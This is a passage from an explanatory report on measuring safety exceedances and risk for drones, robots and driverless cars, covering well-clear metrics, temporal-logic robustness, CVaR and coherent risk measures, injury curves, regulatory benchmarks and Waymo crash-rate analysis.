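Incident reporting still uses the older definition. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines a near mid-air collision as any approach within 500 feet that creates a possibility of collision, or any collision hazard reported by a crew member. Two aircraft that pass 400 feet apart vertically can meet this definition, but would never count as a near mid-air collision in a simulation. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that much of the reported data is subjective and that incidents pilots don't report remain unknown.

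The cylinder is far too large for two small drones. Weinert and colleagues looked for the smallest volume in which no more than about one event in ten would be a collision. If most drones in the airspace are small, 50 feet by 15 feet is enough.

Yes-or-no scoring on volumes like these is still common. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's drone-delivery unit, scored each of 10,000 simulated encounters as true or false. An encounter was true if another aircraft ever entered a cylinder around the drone with a radius and height of 7 metres (or, for hot-air balloons, a sphere with a radius of 17.5 metres). The cylinder has about one four-thousandth of the NMAC volume, so entering it is close to a real collision. The result was true in 980 encounters when the drone took no action and in 34 when it used the better of two avoidance methods.

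A true-or-false result is easy to count and test statistically, so it suits a comparison between two methods. But it does not distinguish among the other 9,966 encounters, in which the aircraft may have passed 8 metres or 800 metres away.

### The penetration integral

The penetration integral combines depth and duration in one number. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, take it from DO-365 and print it as a sum over the time steps of an encounter:

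PI = Σ min[ (4,000 − h) / 4,000 , (450 − v) / 450 ] × (35 − τ) / 35 × Δt

Here h is the projected horizontal miss distance in feet, v the vertical separation in feet, τ the modified tau and Δt the length of a time step in seconds. Each fraction is 0 at the edge of the well-clear volume and 1 at full penetration. The formula multiplies the smaller of the two distance fractions by the time fraction. The result is in seconds, so a score of 5 is equivalent to five seconds of full penetration.

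The sum must include only the points where the limit is violated, although the printed formula covers every point of the flight. For example, if two aircraft at the same height have a projected miss of 8,000 feet and a tau of 70 seconds, both factors equal −1 and their product is +1. Code that followed the formula literally would count each second in this safe state as a second of full penetration.

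Tabassum and Bai also take two thresholds from the standard. A score under 2 is benign and momentary, and one over 10 is significant. Scores in between have no label. The worst score in their simulations was 3.79. They describe that event as benign because its score is far below 10, though it is nearly twice the benign limit of 2.

A longer, shallower violation can score higher than a shorter, deeper one, as two encounters with a closing speed of 500 feet per second show. Both examples hold the values constant to simplify the arithmetic. In the first, the projected miss is 2,000 feet, the vertical separation is 225 feet and tau is 17.5 seconds, so every fraction is 0.5. This lasts ten seconds and scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 10, or 2.5. In the second, the projected miss is 400 feet, the vertical separation is 45 feet and tau is 3.5 seconds, so every fraction is 0.9. One aircraft turns away after two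 seconds, so the score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.62, which counts as benign.

Yet the second pair came closer to colliding. It was about ten seconds from passing inside the NMAC volume, while the first pair was about twenty seconds from passing 2,000 feet apart.

The integral works better when a dangerous course develops slowly. If the second pair had been on the same course from the start and neither had turned, the score would have reached about 19 by the time they passed. It gives too low a score when danger arrives late or passes quickly, even if the aircraft come close. Suppose a crewed aircraft flies alongside a drone, 400 feet away and at the same speed, and descends past it at 3,000 feet per minute. The two are inside the NMAC volume for four seconds. Over 18 seconds, the vertical fraction rises from 0 to 1, when they are level, and falls back to 0, which gives a score of 8.9. Now suppose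 the two fly side by side at the same height, 3,200 feet apart, for a minute. The distance fraction is only 0.2, but the time fraction is 1 because they are within 4,000 feet, so the score is 12. Under the thresholds, the distant formation is classed as significant, while the near-collision falls below that level.

### Severity of Loss of Well Clear

A peak measure keeps only the worst moment of an encounter. The detect-and-avoid standards have a suitable quantity for this, the Severity of Loss of Well Clear (SLoWC), which runs from 0% for aircraft that are well clear to 100% for two aircraft in the same place at the same time. A public script, *R/calculateSLoWC.R*, contains a 2016 version of the calculation by Ethan Pratt and Jacob Kay. It starts from three fractions, each capped at 1:

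- a is the current range divided by the range at which tau would be 35 seconds (or by 4,000 feet, if that is larger).
- b is the projected miss distance divided by 4,000 feet.
- c is the vertical separation divided by 450 feet.

The script combines them in two steps, which simplify to:

SLoWC = 100 × (1 − √[1 − (1 − a²)(1 − b²)(1 − c²)])

If any fraction is 1, the aircraft are outside the volume in that respect and the score is zero. All three fractions affect the result, whereas the penetration integral uses only the smaller of its two distance fractions. Two aircraft that pass 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically, at the edge of the NMAC volume, score 72%.

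The script gives one value for each time step. Taking the highest value in each of the four encounters above produces a very different ranking from the integral:

| Encounter | Penetration integral | Peak SLoWC |
|---|---|---|
| Half penetration for 10 s | 2.5 | 22% |
| 90% penetration for 2 s | 1.62 | 70% |
| Descent past the drone, 400 ft away | 8.9 | 86% |
| Side by side for 60 s, 3,200 ft apart | 12 | 7% |

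The peak corrects the ranking but discards all information about time. Flying side by side at 3,200 feet scores 7% whether it lasts a second or an hour. Duration matters because a gust, a lost radio link or a wrong turn is more likely to bring the aircraft together the longer they fly this way.

A peak also depends on a single reading, so errors affect it more than they affect a sum. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues model position errors with a standard deviation of 37.8 metres (124 feet), which is 3% of the 4,000-foot limit but a quarter of the 500-foot one. The moment of closest approach can also fall between two readings. Weinert and colleagues note that in a simulation with one-second steps, two drones could pass through a small collision volume between updates, and they accept interpolation as a remedy.

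Neither score includes the speed at which the aircraft would have met. Serres and colleagues add it through a five-level scale:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Minimum | any loss of well clear |
| Minor | SLoWC of at least 50%, or relative speed of at least 205 knots |
| Major | both of these |
| Hazardous | NMAC |
| Catastrophic | collision |

On this scale, the side-by-side flight is rated minimum, the half penetration minor, the 90% penetration major and the descent hazardous. Ranking them by peak SLoWC gives the same order. The scale's drawback is the sharp steps between levels. For example, a 70% penetration at 204 knots is rated minor, the same as a 5% penetration at 206 knots.

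The most useful record of a single encounter is probably the peak SLoWC and the number of seconds spent above a fixed depth, such as 50%. The descent past the drone would be recorded as "86%, 9 seconds" and the side-by-side flight as "7%, 0 seconds". Two numbers are harder to rank than one, but keeping them separate prevents a long, shallow violation from outweighing a near-collision.

### Robustness: the distance from satisfying a written rule

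Well clear is one rule with its own specialised scores, but most autonomous systems have many rules, about quantities as different as height, speed and battery charge. Signal temporal logic is a notation for writing such rules precisely enough for a computer to check them against a recording. Its robustness score measures the distance between what the system did and the boundary of the rule. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive value means the system satisfied the rule and a negative value means the system broke it. Unlike NASA's margin formula, which stops at zero, robustness keeps falling as the violation deepens.

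The score follows the structure of the rule. For "height below 120 metres" at one moment, it is 120 minus the height. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets out how to combine such scores. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "always" takes the smallest over a period. "Or" takes the larger of two scores, and "eventually" takes the largest over a period, because one success is enough for either. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this version as the most common in testing and monitoring.

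Take the rule "always fly below 120 metres and slower than 15 metres per second", and five seconds of a drone's flight:

| Second | Height | Height score | Speed | Speed score | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 m | 8 | 13 m/s | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 118 m | 2 | 14 m/s | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 123 m | −3 | 16 m/s | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 126 m | −6 | 17 m/s | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | 119 m | 1 | 14 m/s | 1 | 1 |

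The robustness of the flight is the smallest number in the last column, −6, which comes entirely from the height at second 3. If the drone had flown at 20 metres per second at that moment, its speed score would have been −5, and the robustness would still be −6. So if a software update made the speeding much worse but did not change the height, the logged robustness would stay the same.

The result also depends on the units. With speed in kilometres per hour, the speed score at second 3 is −7.2 instead of −2. The robustness of the flight becomes −7.2, and speed replaces height as the worst violation, although the drone flew the same way.

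*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) illustrates this problem with a robot that must be past position 5 on a track of length 10, with more than 30% battery. At position 6, the robustness stays at 1 for any whole-number battery level from 31% to 100%. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) describes the same problem with speeds of around 60 miles per hour and angles of 1.6 degrees.

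The usual remedy is to rescale each score before combining them, but choosing a scale means judging which violations matter. Dividing each excess by its limit makes the drone 5% too high and 13% too fast. Dividing by the operating range instead, 500 metres for height and 20 metres per second for speed, gives 1.2% and 10%. Neither scale measures harm directly. A drone that hits someone at 17 metres per second carries 28% more kinetic energy than at 15, while the extra danger from 6 metres of height depends on what else is flying there.

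*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) instead uses the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every score into the range from −1 to 1. This suits the paper's purpose of keeping extreme values from dominating a learning algorithm, but it is a poor way to record exceedances. Height violations of 3 and 6 metres become −0.995 and −0.99999, which loses nearly all the information about depth.

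Scaling also matters for well clear, because its conditions mix feet and seconds. Aircraft are well clear if the projected miss is over 4,000 feet, or the vertical separation is over 450 feet, or tau is over 35 seconds. Because the rule uses "or", its robustness is the largest of the three scores. In the encounter with 90% penetration, the scores are −3,600 feet, −405 feet and −31.5 seconds. The raw robustness is therefore −31.5, which comes from the time condition only because its numbers are smaller. Dividing each score by its limit gives −0.9 for all three, compared with −0.5 for the encounter with half penetration. The rescaled robustness thus ranks the two encounters as peak SLoWC does but, like any peak value, doesn't measure how long they lasted.

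The 2021 paper *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* describes a counterpart for duration called time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict on the rule would change. Averaging over the whole flight is also possible but can hide a violation, as it did with NASA's margins. Averaging the last column of the drone's table over only the two seconds in violation gives −4.5. The analyst can report this kind of average separately for each requirement, along with the number of seconds it covers.

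## Turning exceedances into a risk figure and choosing its limit

Once every exceedance has a score, an analyst has to combine the scores into one figure for the whole system, and someone has to decide how high that figure may go. Suppose two delivery robots each have 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. Robot A crosses its safety limit in 100 of them and causes 1 unit of harm each time, where a unit could be $1,000 of medical costs. Robot B crosses its limit once and causes 100 units.

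| Figure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of exceedances | 100 | 1 |
| Mean harm per encounter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% quantile of harm | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |

The count gives no weight to severity, so A looks a hundred times worse. Mean harm, or expected harm, is the total harm divided by the number of encounters. It is the same for both systems, so it does not distinguish frequent bruises from a rare disaster.

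The 99% quantile is the smallest value that harm exceeds in at most 1% of encounters. Financial analysts call it value at risk (VaR). B's 99% quantile is zero however much harm its only accident caused, because that accident falls in the worst 0.1% of encounters.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean harm over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 1% of 1,000 encounters, it is the mean over ten encounters. A's worst ten each have a harm of 1, so its CVaR is 1. B's worst ten are the accident, with a harm of 100, and nine harmless encounters, so its CVaR is 100/10, or 10.

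The worst case is the largest harm on record. It can only rise as the record grows, so it penalizes systems that have operated longer. It is also a poor rule for planning, because a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never start driving.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of such measures, give a formula for CVaR. For harm X and a worst share β:

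CVaR = the minimum, over all values of z, of z + mean[max(0, X − z)] / β

With β = 0.01, the minimum for A is 1, at z = 1, and the minimum for B is 0.1/0.01 = 10, at z = 0. The survey also offers a more intuitive description, the mean of all outcomes at or above the VaR. This shortcut gives 0.1 for B instead of 10, because B's VaR is zero and every encounter has a harm of at least zero, so the mean includes all of them. Most encounters of a reasonably safe system are harmless, so software that uses the shortcut can badly understate the tail risk.

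The result also depends on what share of the worst cases is averaged. The worst 10% has a mean of 1 for both systems, while the worst 0.1% has a mean of 1 for A and 100 for B. An operator who picks the share after seeing the data could therefore make B look either equal to A or a hundred times worse.

All of B's figures depend on a single accident. If B's true rate is one accident per 1,000 encounters, 37% of records this long would contain no accidents, and B would score zero on every line of the table.

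### From impact speed to injury

The example assumed that the harm of each event was known. For a real or simulated crash, analysts often know only the speeds and have to estimate the harm with an injury curve. This gives the probability of an injury of a stated severity at each impact speed or change of velocity. Researchers fit it to past crashes for which they have both the speeds and the medical outcomes, often with a logistic function:

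P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b·v))

Here v is the speed, and a and b are constants that set the position and steepness of the curve. With made-up values of a = 5 and b = 0.1 per km/h, a pedestrian's probability of serious injury is 2% at 10 km/h, 12% at 30 km/h, 50% at 50 km/h and 88% at 70 km/h.

Impact speed suits pedestrians, who weigh little compared with a car. For people inside a vehicle, analysts usually prefer the vehicle's change of velocity, or delta-v, because it reflects how violently the vehicle stops or jerks forward around them. If two vehicles move together after the impact, the delta-v of the first is:

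delta-v = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the first and second vehicle. The tailgating example in case A ended with a closing speed of 8 m/s. Two cars of equal weight would each change velocity by 4 m/s. If the vehicle in front were a lorry ten times as heavy, the car would change by 7.3 m/s and the lorry by only 0.7.

Analysts have to apply the curve to each crash before averaging the probabilities. With the values above, one impact at 10 km/h and another at 50 km/h have a mean injury probability of 26%, but the curve gives only 12% at their average speed of 30 km/h.

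The risk figure for an exceedance without a crash must also include the probability that such an event ends in a collision. If a car that enters a closed lane has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting a worker at 30 km/h, and a collision at that speed has a 12% chance of causing serious injury, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.006 serious injuries. The collision probability is usually far less certain than the injury curve.

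The curve also has weaknesses. Police records leave out many harmless bumps, so a curve fitted to them tends to overstate the danger at low speed. An older pedestrian is more likely to be seriously injured than a younger one at the same speed. A logistic curve also never reaches zero, so the example gives a 0.7% chance of serious injury at a standstill.

Each level of severity needs a separate curve. Combining the levels into a single total requires weights, such as how many broken legs count as one death. These weights are value judgements, and they can change which system has the lower total.

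### Coherent risk measures

The choice between the mean, the quantile and CVaR might seem a matter of taste. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that some choices are irrational. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The deposit is the risk figure, ρ(Z), for a random cost Z. They then ask what rules a sensible deposit would follow. Four of them define a coherent risk measure, an idea from finance:

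- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
- **Translation invariance.** A certain extra cost of $100 raises the deposit by exactly $100.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, so ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

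Majumdar and Pavone add two more requirements. If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for the combined cost must equal the sum of the separate deposits. Two robots with the same distribution of costs must also have the same deposit.

They mainly argue that a robot can make absurd choices if its measure breaks these rules. Many robot planners add the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four cases. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second.

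The quantile also fails in another of their examples, where two options each have three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The corresponding losses are 1, 2 and 3 for the first option, and 1, 1.99 and 10 billion for the second. The 70% quantile is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it chooses the second, accepting a 20% chance of a loss of 10 billion to lower the quantile by 0.01.

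Subadditivity is the rule that the quantile breaks. For example, suppose each of two robots has a 0.8% chance per day of an accident with harm 100, independently of the other. Each has a 99% quantile of zero, because it has accidents on fewer than 1% of days. But at least one of them has an accident on 1.6% of days, so the 99% quantile for the pair is 100. A regulator who checked the robots one at a time would approve both without requiring a deposit.

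CVaR passes the same test. At the 1% level, each robot scores 100 × 0.8%/1%, or 80, and the pair scores about 101, well below the sum of 160. If the robots run the same software and always fail on the same days, the pair scores the full 160. This sensitivity to shared failures is useful for fleets, where a common fault can remove the benefit of spreading risk over many vehicles.

Subadditivity guarantees that the combined risk of two robots is no more than the sum of their separate risks only if each robot's costs stay the same when both operate. Robots that share a space can create new costs. Ten drones in one area form 45 pairs that could collide, and twenty form 190, so doubling the fleet could more than quadruple the risk of collisions among them. No property of the risk measure prevents that. Majumdar and Pavone also question whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, such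 as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright while it looks at a target, because the robot can't do the two tasks separately.

The rules also don't determine how B's risk compares with A's. The mean, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six, but B's risk equals A's under the mean, is 10 times A's under CVaR and is 100 times A's under the worst case. Any measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs for different shares, so someone still has to choose the weights.

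That choice is easier to interpret because every coherent measure equals the mean cost under the worst of a set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR at 1%, the set lets any outcome be up to 100 times as likely as in the record. In the worst case, B's accident happens in one encounter out of 10, which gives the score of 10. An analyst who thinks the true accident rate could be up to 100 times the recorded rate therefore has a reason to use the 1% level.

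An operation can also fail a CVaR limit even though each of its parts passes. Suppose every trip on route 1 has an exceedance of 5, while on route 2 one trip in 200 has an exceedance of 10 and the rest have none. Both routes have a CVaR of 5 at the 1% level. If half of all trips use each route, a quarter of the worst 1% of combined trips have an exceedance of 10 and the rest have 5, so the combined CVaR is 6.25. With a limit of 6, both routes pass but the fleet fails. Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar problem over time, in which a plan is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every situation possible one step later.

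### Target levels and budgets

The simplest kind of limit is a target level of safety, which caps the probability of a stated harm. Aviation relies heavily on such targets. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets the spacing between air routes using a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour (one per 200 million hours) for each dimension of separation.

The limit depends on which kind of flying the regulator uses as its model. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* gives a rate of about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for passenger jets worldwide and one per 4 million for general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) in the United States. A drone fleet that flies a million hours a year would be allowed one collision every 650 years under the jet standard and one every four years under the general aviation standard.

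Road regulators have used the same approach more loosely. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) suggested a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. For a vehicle averaging 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles. For a shuttle averaging 10 mph, it is one per 100 million miles, or three times as many deaths per mile.

A limit on deaths alone also leaves injuries out. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a separate budget for each class of severity. Developers divide all possible incidents into types, estimate how often each type occurs, and work out what share of it ends in each class. The total for every class must stay below its budget:

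Σ (frequency of incident type k × share that ends in class j) < budget for class j

In one of their illustrations, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The example below uses that split, but its other numbers are made up. All frequencies are per million hours.

| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Frequency | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
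|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 to 70 km/h | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 7.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Budget | | 8 | 4 | 0.1 |

The system fails because it exceeds the limit for deaths, although it stays below the limits for the other two classes. The developer has to cut the faster collisions by more than half, and no reduction in light injuries can substitute for that cut. An injury curve would supply the shares.

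The norm can also cover exceedances that harm nobody. Warg and colleagues set a separate budget for frights, such as when a car approaches a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h from less than a metre away. Of the two delivery robots, A would meet a budget of 150 minor harms and 0.5 major harms per 1,000 encounters, but B would exceed it.

The norm, a design method from a Swedish research institute and several vehicle companies, does not set the size of the budgets, partly because society has to accept them. Its developers acknowledge that stating how many people a vehicle may kill per hour will be controversial, but argue that existing standards also contain such allowances, less visibly.

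### Human drivers as the benchmark

Public debate about driverless cars mostly uses a relative limit, which is that the cars should be no worse than human drivers. In 2017 a German ethics commission wrote that authorities should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition known as a positive risk balance. The German car industry in particular has adopted this condition, according to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

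Comparing automated cars with the existing fleet can credit the driving software for safety gains that come from other equipment. Suppose the existing fleet has 100 crashes over a given distance, and new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 over the same distance when people drive them. If the new cars have 90 crashes under computer control, the company can report 10% fewer crashes than the fleet, even though the software has 12.5% more crashes than people driving the same cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

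People also disagree about how much better than average a computer should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate a system four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

The careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such people drive 10% of the miles and cause 40% of the crashes, the others have a crash rate two thirds of the average. A system with a crash rate 80% of the average would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

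Britain has put this benchmark into law. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation on draft safety principles, explains that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer than they would be without them. Vehicles could meet the first aim but not the second. If they caused 20% fewer casualties per mile but made travel so cheap that total mileage rose by 30%, casualties would rise by 4%.

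The British draft defines its standard by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, rather than by a crash rate. A vehicle can therefore be tested before it has driven many miles. The government expects vehicles that behave this way to produce better outcomes, but the link from behaviour to casualties is still an assumption. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

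The UN has chosen the same benchmark for its first global rules on fully driverless vehicles. A UN body adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The text quoted in the British consultation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" and freedom from unreasonable risk. But the draft prescribes no single numerical threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and regulators judge whether it is good enough.

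The EU, the UK, China and the United States have endorsed the UN rules, a UN official said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Endorsement does not by itself change American law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator can order recalls. A recall requires a specific defect that creates unreasonable risk. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that a car with a high crash rate but no identifiable fault can stay on the road. For example, a fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might make a city's roads more dangerous without having a defect that would justify a recall.

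### The risk ratio in collision avoidance

Aviation has a relative limit with an exact definition. A risk ratio is an estimated risk divided by a reference risk. For systems that avoid other aircraft, the reference is the same set of encounters without the system:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

Analysts usually estimate both probabilities by simulation. A ratio of 1 means the system has no net effect, and a lower ratio is better. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that TCAS, the system on airliners, cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) if one of the two aircraft carries it and about 62 (a ratio of about 0.016) if both do and their pilots follow its advice.

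Small drones have a looser limit: the 2020 edition of a standard from the American body ASTM allows a ratio of up to 0.30 for encounters with crewed aircraft that lack ADS-B, the equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, compared this limit with simulated pilots avoiding each other by sight at the minimum legal visibility. The pilots' ratios ranged from 0.004 to 0.24, all below the drone limit.

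Drones compare better with pilots once the analysis accounts for their small size. Underhill and colleagues multiplied each ratio by the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision, which is 2.5% for two crewed aircraft and between 0.06% and 0.1% for a drone and a crewed aircraft. The product is 0.0001 to 0.006 for pilots and 0.00018 to 0.0003 for a drone that just meets the standard.

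Underhill and colleagues conclude that the standard makes drones at least as safe as current practice. That is true for most of the range of collision risk found for pilots, but the drones' risk is two to three times that at the low end of that range. They consider this gap small and argue that the simulation overstates how well pilots avoid collisions, because it gives them perfect knowledge of the other aircraft's position and speed once they have seen it.

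A risk ratio leaves out how often encounters happen. A drone with a ratio of 0.2 over a busy airfield can have more near-collisions than one with a ratio of 0.4 over empty farmland. Underhill and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that a pilot's duty to give way doesn't depend on how crowded the sky is. That justifies using the ratio to test equipment, but an authority approving a particular route also needs the encounter rate.

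The ratio can also hide near-collisions that the system itself causes. Suppose a set of encounters produces 100 near-collisions without a system. One system leaves 28 of them unresolved and causes no others. A second leaves 20 unresolved, but its manoeuvres cause 8 near-collisions in encounters that would have ended safely. Both have a ratio of 0.28 and meet the 0.30 limit. Underhill and colleagues therefore report the unresolved and induced parts of the ratio separately, and say that a large induced part should cause concern.

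### The dispute over net risk

The same issue arises in the debate about driverless cars. Koopman and Widen argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not enough, because a net figure can fall while the risk to a particular group rises. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In Koopman's later version, American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on marked school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. He thinks the public would rightly reject this outcome, even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

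The examples are deliberately extreme, and Koopman says he doesn't expect anything like them to happen. He and Widen quote a less extreme case from another researcher, in which 1,000 fewer car occupants die but 100 more pedestrians do. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report on ethics, which recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls.

The examples combine an increase in a group's risk with a pattern in the remaining harm, which Koopman calls a risk hot spot. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a town has 100 road deaths, 5 of them children, and automation reduces the total to 4, all children. The share of victims who are children rises from 5% to 100%, but fewer children die, so automation has not transferred any risk to them. The town has good reason to look for a common cause, but the case for keeping the old cars is much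 weaker than in Koopman's example.

Defenders of net benefit reply that people also die when deployment is delayed. According to Koopman and Widen, Kalra and Groves took this position in a 2017 report, arguing that cars 10% safer than human drivers should already be on the road. The British government argues more mildly in its consultation, warning that a standard above careful and competent driving would probably delay deployment and its safety benefits. In Koopman's example, banning the cars would save the 10,000 children but bring back the old system's 40,000 deaths, some of which would also be of children.

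The strength of this reply depends on the size of the fleet. If every American car became 10% safer, a year's delay would mean about 4,000 additional deaths. With only 1% of driving automated, the figure would be about 40, and a pause to repair a dangerous fault would do relatively little harm. Defenders can answer that an early pause may also delay the fleet's growth, which would make the true death toll higher.

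The choice in Koopman's example also changes because the fault can be repaired. Engineers can look for and fix whatever makes the cars run red lights near schools, and in the meantime a regulator could keep most of the cars' benefit by banning them only from school zones. The two sides then disagree mainly about what the cars may do until the repair is ready.

Koopman instead proposes treating safety as several constraints that a vehicle must meet at the same time. It must have a positive risk balance, add no substantial risk to any identifiable group, follow the road rules and have no unresolved defects. This resembles the quantitative risk norm, which also forbids trading one class of harm for another. Warg and colleagues warn that a norm allowing few deaths in total would hardly be acceptable if it assigned all of them to children.

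A rule against raising any group's risk is harder to test than a limit on net risk. If a regulator checks 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse off when none is. Small groups also have so few accidents that a real increase could go unnoticed for years. A workable rule would probably name a few vulnerable groups in advance and count near misses as well as injuries.

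The evidence so far does not suggest that the largest American robotaxi fleet has shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians. The British consultation quotes Waymo's claim that, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers. But these figures do not count road workers separately, and they were the people most at risk when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

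## Building accident rates from operational data

A claim such as "82% fewer injury crashes" compares two accident rates. To produce it, an analyst has to define the outcome, find every case, measure the exposure, choose a benchmark, align the two sets of data and give an interval for the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, took all of these steps for driverless cars in July 2026. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas and found that Waymo had 68% fewer per mile.

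### Which crashes count

The records are crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. Since 2021, this order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Until June 2025, the order set almost no minimum level of damage, and one company reported a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park.

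The files can contain several reports of the same crash. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in 2023, and its owner General Motors both reported the same crashes, as did Waymo and the contractor that handled its test drivers. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Teoh and colleagues then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes. They also excluded two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

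Companies write these reports themselves, so a missing one is hard to notice. In 2024, Cruise accepted a consent order from NHTSA after failing to report fully on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that its records are missing any injury crashes, given its legal duty to report them and the sensors on its cars.

Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records, where the reporting threshold is much higher than for autonomous vehicles, usually an injury or $1,000 of damage. Drivers also fail to report many crashes that meet this threshold. By a federal estimate, more than half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries go unreported.

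To make the crash data comparable, Teoh and colleagues read every crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, so 22% were at least possibly reportable. Waymo's cars had 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with nobody in the driver's seat.

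That judgement has a very large effect on the result. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, and human drivers had 4.06 reported crashes per million miles:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Ratio to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| All in the usable set | 372 | 7.4 | 1.8 |

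The last row is not a fair comparison, since police files contain few scrapes of that kind. An analyst who divided the federal count by Waymo's mileage would conclude that the cars crash 80% more often than people. Older figures have the same problem. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives 63 crashes in 4.1 million miles for Waymo's test cars from 2015 to 2019, or 15 per million, but California required reports of any damage in those years.

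Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal files, which appeared in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They infer that people report even fewer crashes than their coding assumed, which would make the result conservative. However, 16% of the 577 "no" cases is about 92 crashes, and the three groups together include about 180 crashes with signs of police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 159 may still be right, but the check doesn't show that it is too high.

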